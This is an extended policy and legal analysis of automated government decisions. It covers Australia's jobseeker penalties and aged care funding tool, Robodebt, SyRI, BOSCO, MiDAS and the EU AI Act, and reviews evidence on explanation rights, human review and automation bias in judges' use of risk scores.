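The 2022 Act also required the head of the department to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. Parliament set no deadline, and the department put its draft aside after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that the framework would match one planned for the whole government. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have made the safeguards and revised them later. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when penalties resumed.

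On 26 October 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations restarted cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. It said it had corrected the dates and rewritten the notices. Cancellations for persistent failures remain paused. In August Simon Duggan, who heads the department, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would return only once there were safeguards to ensure human involvement and the proper use of discretion where the law requires it. He expected this in the first quarter of 2027.

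It makes sense to treat the two faults differently, because programmers can correct a date but cannot supply a judgement that the law expects someone to make. However, the department has delayed the rarer penalty and restored the more common one. Persistent failures led to 985 cancellations in 27 months, compared with more than 80,000 in a single year under the rules that have resumed.

The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations opposed the restart. They said the department had not answered their questions about whether the framework was lawful, and that people often waited more than three hours on the phone for help with a penalty. They also want the whole framework abolished, so repairing the software would not resolve their objection. Even if a court found every future cancellation lawful, a cancellation could still leave a person below the poverty line without payments for four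 weeks.

### How the aged care tool sets funding

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians who need continuing help at home have received it mainly through a programme called Support at Home. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool includes 11 established tests and questionnaires on topics such as memory, mobility and depression, and the assessor uses the ones that apply.

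An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding class in three steps, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). It identifies what the person can do, then how well their needs are already being met. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support. The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in a more basic programme, or no continuing help. A second algorithm assigns a priority category for Support at Home.

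A person asks the questions, and an official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. But the law leaves the delegate no choice about the level, which the system determines. The Aged Care Act 2024 requires classification decisions to follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules. The department reads rule 81-10 as so prescriptive that nobody may recommend or approve a different level of continuing home support.

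Suppose an assessor visits a woman with early dementia and enters the answers, and the software assigns her level 3. Having watched her try to use her stove, the assessor thinks she needs level 4. When the programme began, level 3 was worth about A$22,000 a year and level 4 about A$30,000. The assessor can correct a wrong answer, but all the answers are correct. The software has an override button for recommending residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care. The department told assessors not to use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, and said it would monitor how they used it.

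The legal authority for the woman's result becomes harder to see at each stage. Parliament passed the Act and the government made the Rules, which set out the first two steps of the calculation but not the equations for the third. An official noted this in an internal email of October 2025, and added that experts could still examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A regression equation is indeed easy to read, but that was little use to the woman while the department did not share it.

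### The case for consistency

The department's defence is that people with similar needs should get the same funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This is a serious argument, because money for aged care is limited, and if some assessors are more generous than others, their clients may get help at other people's expense. Before the algorithm, an older person could benefit from a sympathetic assessor while someone else lost out, and neither would know.

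But assessors still use judgement when they decide how to ask a question and which answer fits. An assessor who isn't allowed to change a level openly also has a reason to slant the answers until the tool gives the level they think is right, and that leaves a worse record than an override with written reasons. In 2026 the department added a way to edit completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that an expert criticised the change for avoiding the deeper questions about the tool.

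Consistency also matters less if the results are consistently wrong. In answers prepared for likely questions about accuracy, staff cited the more than 22,000 assessments the department had used to build the algorithm, which came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the department, was more cautious. It mainly judged whether the data could support a classification system running alongside funding assessments, with a person possibly still making the final decision. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding, and warned the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

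At about the time the consultants were giving this advice, the government decided to do the opposite and remove the override. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing the decision came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The timing suggests that cost played a part, because assessors who disagree with the tool after meeting someone in difficulty will probably want to raise the level more often than lower it.

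Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department cites its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to refine the classification. Both accounts can be right, because the department tried out the questions and collected data, which is different from testing whether the final algorithm gives people the care they need.

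Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* also notes that no study shows how well the assessments predict which services people use or how they fare. It argues that the 11 instruments each have an error rate and that these errors compound. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm combines the instruments, because several imperfect measures can give a better estimate together than any one alone. Near the boundary between two levels, even a small error can cost someone thousands of dollars a year.

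### Reviews, votes and a finding of unreasonableness

Someone who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Of the 541 requests whose outcomes Aged Care Guide reports, people withdrew 215 and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers upheld the original decision in 92 of the remaining 224 and changed it or set it aside in 132, or 59 per cent.

People who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case, so the 59 per cent figure cannot be applied to all classifications. The figure also doesn't show that review can replace an override. If rule 81-10 also binds the reviewers, they can presumably correct mistaken answers but cannot help the woman whose answers were all correct.

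By mid-2026 the rule had become politically contentious. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that the comparison is imperfect because an assessor still interviews each person at home. The legal position also differs, because officials acted without authority under Robodebt, while officials here say the law does not let them do anything else.

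Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill to let assessors change a result when their clinical judgement indicated that it was inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment. The Senate passed the bill despite the governing Labor Party's opposition, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised his own oversight mechanism. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) describes him as "cornered" into it. In August, Aged Care Insite reported that Labor had moved to shut down debate on the bill.

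The Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026, the day the jobseeker penalties resumed. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the office found the department had administered the system unreasonably. In the jobseeker case, the office had found that officials acted contrary to law. The Ombudsman's governing statute treats these as separate grounds for criticism, so the office can criticise an agency that acted unreasonably but within its powers.

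The Ombudsman objected that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not see how answers became results. The office wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on explaining and auditing automated decisions, and noted that the department had run its trials before the tool and the law took their current form.

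The Ombudsman's finding concerns how the department ran the system. The Ombudsman did not check whether the classifications were clinically accurate or measure how often they were wrong. The finding would hold even if most classifications were right, and it does not prove that the tool underestimates people's needs.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. How much the new route helps will depend on how "exceptional" is defined, and the woman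 with the stove may not qualify.

In November, a Senate committee went further in an interim report, calling for immediate legislation to restore the override and blaming flawed scoring for severe delays in care, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. The tool is probably only one cause of those delays. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool's flaws alongside long waits for assessments and services, higher prices and the design of the fees.

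### Can a computer exercise discretion?

Australian law has no settled answer. In guidance to agencies, the Ombudsman's office says the courts have not made clear whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises against automating one without independent legal advice. In the closest leading case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive interest on his debt. A majority of the Federal Court held that there had been no decision to waive it, because no official had actually reached that conclusion. A statute can avoid this result by treating a program's output as an official's decision, as the social security law does.

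German law sets out in advance which decisions can be fully automated. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is an authority's room to judge whether a loosely worded condition is met.

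Under such a rule, changing "must" to "may" in the jobseeker law would have ended any permission to fully automate the cancellation. Someone at the department would still have had to notice the change, but its lawyers would have had a specific question to ask. The second German condition would be little obstacle to the aged care tool, because the Australian rules leave no discretion over the level. That condition protects people from machines exercising judgement, and a government can meet it by keeping officials in charge of discretionary decisions. But a government can also meet it by abolishing the discretion, and the German rule does not protect people from that.

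Section 35a also covers less than its wording suggests. German tax and social security procedures have their own codes, which allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The nearest German equivalents of the jobseeker penalties would fall under the social security code. Section 35a is also an ordinary statute, so the legislature can make exceptions to it.

Australia took a different approach in 2026 with the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Amendments to the scheme's law allow some decisions that involve discretion to be automated. Healthed considers the scheme's assessment reforms more similar to the aged care tool than Robodebt is, because they appear to rely on disability scores and on weightings that the public cannot see.

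There is a reasonable case for automating some discretion. Much legal discretion is already routine in practice, because large agencies steer their staff with manuals and checklists. A program applies the same considerations to everyone without omitting any, and leaves a record that others can test. It can also issue favourable decisions quickly, and few people would want to wait for an official to confirm that they may keep their payment.

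The main objection is that legislatures grant discretion for cases they could not foresee. A program can take into account only what its designers included or its training data contained, so it is least reliable in those cases. Someone who misses an appointment because of a flood needs a decision-maker who can recognise that floods matter, even if the form has no box for them. More capable software might handle such cases too, but the department would have to show that it did so reliably.

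One way to reconcile these arguments is to let a program grant, continue or restore support, but require a person to consider the case before refusing or removing it. This division would not suit every scheme, because with a fixed budget a decision in one person's favour can lengthen another's wait. The jobseeker software did the opposite, since cancellation was automatic but an official had to act to accept an excuse. A clause permitting automation does not settle whether a particular decision is lawful. The jobseeker law had such a clause, but the cancellations were still unlawful because neither the program nor the officials considered what the discretion required.

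### Rules for the next system

The Australian government promised a general legal framework for automated decisions in response to the Royal Commission, and the Attorney-General's Department has consulted on one. Until it exists, each scheme depends on its own statute. The employment department also gave the promise as the reason for delaying safeguards that Parliament had already ordered.

Drafting guidance on automated decisions also appeared in 2026, and the employment department and Services Australia have adopted a protocol on who must consult whom when legislation changes. Focusing on drafting is sensible, because that is where the jobseeker amendment went wrong. But Services Australia did ask the right question in 2021, so a protocol would have helped only if it had required someone to answer by comparing the new wording with what the program did.

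Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has also proposed a bill on automated decisions. Like Ruston's, it would need support in the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. Ministers therefore have considerable control over which limits on their own departments' systems become law.

### What people can do with a law

Because a statute governed the jobseeker penalties, outside lawyers could check the program against it and find the fault. The department then had to stop, and people who had lost payments could claim money back. If her assessor entered the right answers, the older woman at level 3 has no such argument, because no rule was broken. She can ask for a review, but her best hope is that politicians change the rule, which one chamber of Parliament has already voted to do.

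Legal authority gives people a standard for checking a decision and someone to hold responsible for that standard. Both matter, and Robodebt's victims had to fight for years to establish them. But a statute does not show that a formula measures need accurately, and officials can follow the law exactly without being able to explain a result. The woman might accept level 3 if she could see how the third step of the calculation treated her dementia, or she might find a mistake in it. Until October 2026 the department had not published enough for her to check that step.

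## What must people be told, and how can they challenge the result?

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to find out why a decision was made, dispute it and have it corrected. It depends partly on what the agency discloses, and an agency can disclose four things about an automated decision. The woman in the Robodebt example, who worked for half the year and then received benefits while earning nothing, could have used all four.

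| Disclosure | What the department could have told her | The challenge it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of use | A computer calculated this debt of A$2,275 | Asking whether the law allows that, or asking for a person to check |
| General explanation | The system spreads a yearly total from an employer evenly over all 26 fortnights | Disputing the method, for everyone it affects |
| Individual explanation | It assumed you earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefit | Appealing because a fact about you is wrong |
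| Counterfactual explanation | Payslips showing no earnings in those fortnights would cancel the debt | Deciding whether to appeal, and with what evidence |

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in a 2017 article, partly because an organisation can give them without revealing its formula. This is also a weakness, because the woman could have sent her payslips and cleared her own debt without learning that the method was unlawful. Some counterfactuals are true but useless to the person, such as "you would have qualified if you were ten years older".

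Many agencies do not even tell people that they automate decisions. In October 2025 Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, examined the websites of 23 federal agencies that have statutory authority to automate decisions and found that only 17 per cent disclosed that they did so (*Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)*, 2026). From 10 December 2026, agencies must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate and the personal information they use. They don't have to notify the people affected, who also gain no right to request information or contest the decision. A Western Australian law that started in July 2026 requires notice, information on request, and a way to ask for human intervention.

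Canada publishes a good deal about how it sorts visitor visa applications, but this does little for the people it refuses. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the government's published assessment of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The documents describe a decision tree, a readable type of model, which can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone, so officers make all the refusals. An officer refused one traveller with a four-hour layover because his finances were "insufficient", although he had declared C$1,500 for his time in Canada. His friend asked on Reddit how much would have been enough. Reddit users are not a representative sample, but the example shows why explaining the software in general can't replace explaining an individual decision, especially when a person made it.

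### Why anyone is owed reasons

American due process generally entitles people to notice of what the government plans to do to them and a hearing where they can argue against it. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron found that many automated systems kept no record of how they reached a result, so notices lacked usable reasons and hearing officers had nothing to examine. She wanted systems to generate an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to learn how readily people trust computers, and to explain in detail why they had relied on one.

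One objection to having an expert examine the software is the cost. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the person's interest and the risk of error against the burden on the government. A $50,000 examination would seem excessive for one woman's $2,000 debt, but if the same software was used to charge 10,000 people, the examination would cost $5 for each of them. Citron argued that courts should count this wider benefit.

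An audit trail would show which rule the computer applied, but the rule itself may be indefensible. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns adapts a test that political philosophers apply to laws. He argues that whoever uses an algorithm must be able to justify it by standards that all reasonable people could accept, even if their moral or religious views differ. Under this test, the Dutch benefits office could not justify its nationality indicator merely by showing that it predicted errors. It would also have to defend treating people differently by nationality, in terms that a foreign parent could reasonably accept. People who complain are bound by the test too, so they can't demand that an agency follow their private convictions. But the test may be too easy to pass, because almost everyone accepts "fairness" and "need" as reasons, and an agency can cite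 both without explaining why it set a cutoff at 8 instead of 7.

Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who govern owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person affected. Citizens need to be able to tell whether those who use power have the authority to do so and are using it properly, and they can't if they don't understand how that power works. This seems right for faults that no single case reveals. A Dutch parent with a perfect explanation of her own score would not have learned that the office was checking foreigners more often than other people. Specialists can examine a system for the public, but they depend on what officials show them. Australia's Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after departments misled him.

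### Two objections to disclosure

Officials' own reasoning is often opaque, even to them. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) conclude that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold people. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, argues that opaque welfare decisions long predate artificial intelligence.

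This objection defeats the demand for a complete account of how a machine works, which nobody could give of a judge either, but it leaves the demand for reasons intact. An appeal court asks whether a judge's reasons justify the decision, not whether they describe what went on in the judge's head. An agency can also give reasons for an automated decision, provided its system actually applied them.

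The other objection is that disclosure helps people evade fraud checks. Zajko mentions a Dutch system from the mid-2000s that compared a household's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. Someone who knew about the check could leave a tap running. Disclosure does weaken indicators like this one, which people can change while still committing fraud. The objection hardly applies to eligibility rules. If a benefit is for families with incomes under €20,000, publishing the limit tells people who qualifies, and to cheat they would still have to falsify their income. Even for fraud indicators, an agency can show the details to a court or an independent auditor and tell the public in general terms what data it uses.

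### Secret formulas in American courts

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and dismissed teachers partly on that basis. The software company SAS treated the calculation as a trade secret. A teachers' union and several of its members sued, and their expert could not reproduce the scores from the material SAS allowed him to see. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that their due process claim could go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He also noted that an error in one score could alter others, because EVAAS rated teachers against one another.

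Unlike the Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, Smith thought that seeing some of the inputs was not enough. Under his solution, a company such as SAS may keep its trade secrets, but a public body may not use them to dismiss people. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a spreadsheet formula to calculate annual care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. In 2011 some budgets fell sharply, and when people asked why, officials replied that the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people, and the court made the state disclose the formula. An ACLU lawyer later said experts had found that the state discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps,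 then built the formula on the rest.

Judge Lynn Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, and that the notices did not explain why budgets had fallen. An earlier order had already stopped Idaho from cutting people's budgets without adequate notice. In a settlement the court approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new tool. A proper individual explanation would have helped a person argue for more care, but only the general explanation revealed that the formula was based on bad data.

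### SyRI and the right to private life

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch authorities combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, benefits, housing and debt records, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Local authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. It flagged people as worth investigating, and the government kept the resulting reports in a register for up to two years. The government didn't routinely tell people that it had processed their data or flagged them. It also refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew how it worked.

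Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the SyRI legislation. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it could not verify how SyRI worked, or the government's assurance that the model was simple, so it could not determine whether the risk of discrimination was under control. Unlike the Idaho court, the Dutch court ruled against the government without finding a fault in the calculation, because nobody outside the government could check it. The government did not appeal.

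### What counts as an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK's credit as too poor. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the firm claimed trade secrecy.

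The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that the company could give a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then balances the two sides' interests.

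The same law binds public bodies, so the ruling matters to people refused a benefit as well as to those refused a phone contract. The duty covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had held in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it, so an agency might not be able to avoid the duty just by having an official give final approval.

### The code behind Spain's electricity subsidy

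In Spain the dispute was about the most detailed kind of general explanation. Electricity companies use BOSCO, a government program, to check who qualifies for a subsidy on household bills. FSFE (2026) recounts that the rules became stricter after a 2016 court ruling and that existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), by the Spanish transparency organisation Civio, reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential recipients were getting the subsidy, when the government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed a complicated procedure, faulty software and unexplained rejections, though these figures can't show how much each contributed.

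Civio asked for the source code in 2018. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code. That year Civio revealed errors that kept eligible people from receiving the subsidy, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Two lower courts then refused to order the code's release, for reasons set out in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). A ministry official had testified that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and reach connected databases, which held tax records and data on disability and gender violence. The National High Court also thought the code was unnecessary, because the program was only a tool and judges could still review each decision it produced.

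On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio, whose own account of the case (Civio, 2025) gives the court's main reasons. BOSCO decides automatically without explaining its decisions to applicants, and a single error can have a "multiplier effect" across thousands of them. The state owns the software and doesn't sell it, which weakens its intellectual property claim. On security, the judges replied that designers can anticipate most risks, that outside scrutiny can also expose flaws, and that the government's argument would justify keeping all public code secret. They also noted that no independent authority checked whether such programs worked properly.

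According to the ruling, the public may need a program's code to compare the program with the law. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further and argues that public algorithms should be as transparent as regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. That argument is strongest for a rule-based system like BOSCO, whose code contains the rules it applies, and much weaker for a neural network.

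Access to the code helps organisations such as Civio more than it helps a rejected applicant, who still needs to know which condition she failed. The judgment also did not reopen anyone's application. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests that cite the judgment and target systems in social security and public employment services.

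### Accused of fraud by MiDAS

An explanation is of little use if it arrives after the appeal deadline. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and for almost two years used it to accuse people of fraud automatically. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. It could average a person's earnings over a quarter, as Robodebt later did over a year, so someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter and then claimed benefits appeared to have hidden wages.

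Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot show. To establish intent, the agency used MiDAS to send people a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not respond within ten days, the system found that they had committed fraud. They then had 30 days to appeal a decision that many had never seen. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. Some people first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

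The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. Robert Charette, writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, gives the results.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, fully automated | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final total, fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final total, with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted figure of 93 per cent comes from the first batch. Based on the final total, only about 15 per cent of automated fraud findings were correct. Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

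A federal lawsuit filed in 2015 ended in a 2017 settlement that barred the agency from finding fraud by computer alone. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had taken, led a separate class action for damages. The agency argued that he had missed state law's six-month deadline for suing, which it said began with the fraud notice. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, ruling that the six months began when the state took people's property. In 2022 it held that the plaintiffs could seek damages under the state constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

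### When officials refuse to check

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, a foreign citizen in Australia who had a document proving the computer wrong but could not get anyone to read it. He had applied for a protection visa, been refused, and appealed to a tribunal. One division ruled in his favour and sent his application back to the Department of Home Affairs. Another division, which was handling his wife's case, stated that it had no jurisdiction over him because the first had already dealt with his appeal.

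Staff recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction, but did not record the reason. The department's software treated this record as showing that he had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work while he waited. His employer suspended him, leaving the family with no income for more than two months.

His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Officials told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa, then rejected that application because he supposedly had no protection claim pending. They rejected a second application because the cancellation still stood. When he complained, they told him they could not review a decision after making it, and that he should stop complaining. They granted his third application without explaining what had gone wrong.

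The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. An individual explanation of the cancellation would have pointed Mr D's lawyer to the incomplete record. But no official was willing to look for the mistake, even though the department already had everything it needed to find it. The department accepted all six recommendations, including to apologise, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, and review its safeguards for automated decisions.

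### The AI Act's right to explanation

Under the current text of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*), people have a right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes many in public benefits, migration, policing and justice, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and other laws can restrict it.

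It is unclear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. An Austrian government guide for consumers gave the date as 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). EU amendments to the Act, published on 24 July 2026, delay the rules for listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but do not mention Article 86 (Council of the European Union, 2026). On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those delayed. An agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and the amendments don't settle the point.

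People may have to wait even longer for explanations from systems already in use. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were in service before the delayed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. But public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

The Act also covers only software that meets its definition of AI. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an AI system "infers" how to produce its outputs. A program that only divides a yearly income by 26 probably doesn't do this, so the right to an explanation might not have helped anyone with a debt like those Robodebt produced. Article 86 does not require whoever explains a decision to reconsider it. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, wants guidelines to ensure that explanations are useful and connected to a means of redress.

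### Which disclosures led to corrections

General explanations led to the widest corrections, mostly when an organisation with lawyers and experts obtained them. The people whose budgets were cut by Idaho's formula could make little sense of it until the ACLU had it examined. Civio found BOSCO's errors years before it won the right to see the code, which suggests that a specification and test results can be enough to expose some faults. These cases support Lazar's claim that the community is owed an explanation too.

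SyRI and Houston's use of unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers both ended because the systems were secret. The rulings protected people from future decisions but did not establish whether any particular fraud flag or teacher's score had been wrong. In Michigan, the agency reversed the false accusations after people sued, because it then had to review cases that individuals had missed the chance to appeal.

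Individual explanations are still necessary because a sound formula can give a wrong result on one person's data, but Mr D's case shows the risk of relying on them alone. Neither telling people that an algorithm was used nor giving them a counterfactual explanation corrected a decision by itself in any of these cases. This is weak evidence against either practice, because so few agencies have offered them.

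## Does human review make the decision legitimate?

Laws and policies on automated decisions often require an official to make or approve the final decision. An official can notice circumstances the software has no field for, such as a flood that kept a jobseeker from an appointment, and use discretion. When someone loses a benefit, the official has to give reasons and answer for the result.

These benefits depend on the official really reviewing the case. The officials who dealt with Mr D had a document proving the computer wrong and did not act on it. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff were involved, perhaps because those cases were easier. Even so, staff let through almost 10,000 wrong findings.

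### Deferring too much and overriding badly

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output without properly checking it against other information. Psychologists have studied it in aircraft cockpits, where a pilot may miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or act on a false alarm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises this research, reporting that time pressure and complex tasks make the bias worse, while having to account for one's decisions reduces it. Police in London showed the same bias when they used live facial recognition. They judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were, according to a study cited in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

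Officials can also make decisions worse by overriding the tool. Suppose a tool gets 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. An official who approves everything leaves 100 errors. An official who reverses a tenth of the decisions at random corrects 10 errors and creates 90 new ones, which leaves 180. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them reverse wrong decisions. Even if the total number of errors falls, the system becomes less equal if the official mostly reverses harsh results for people of one race.

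### What judges do with risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies or sex offences. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just above and just below a cutoff for a sentencing recommendation. Their risks were nearly the same, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommendation to avoid prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But fewer than half of those with this recommendation avoided incarceration.

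Among nonviolent offenders, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so overall use of prison and jail stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again did not detect a gain in public safety or a fall in incarceration.

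One reason was that judges were more lenient with young defendants than the tool recommended. Young people get high scores because age is a strong predictor of crime. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. A judge who is lenient because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old is using discretion for its intended purpose, even if this means ignoring information that helps predict crime.

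Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores had most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score.

Kentucky's bail decisions make it possible to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation. After an arrest, a court employee telephoned a judge with the details of the case and the defendant's risk level, and the judge decided on bail within minutes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the score sheet used to calculate that risk level. A pending case added 7 points, while earlier misdemeanours, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a settled local address added 2 points each. A defendant with all four had 13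 points and counted as moderate risk. Having no verified means of support added 1 more point, which was enough to make the same defendant high risk.

In June 2011 a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90 per cent of defendants. Before then, judges granted it in about a third of cases. The law added a recommendation to the risk scores judges already received, and the scoring method stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Among defendants just below the cutoff for high risk, the recommendation increased release without money bail by about 50 per cent.

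Judges could still override the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4. (This measures who left jail, whereas Albright measured who could leave without paying.)

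The recommendation also created a racial gap. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, it raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white people but 9.4 points for Black people. Before the law changed, judges had treated the two groups similarly. Most of the gap arose because judges with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, so it doesn't necessarily mean that individual judges treated their own defendants differently by race.

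Albright suggests that the recommendation changed decisions by protecting judges who followed it from blame. If a defendant commits a violent crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can shift blame to the legislature, while one who released the defendant against a recommendation to detain would take all of it. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, recommendations weaken one of the main reasons for keeping an official in charge, because officials are held less accountable when they follow the software and more accountable when they don't.

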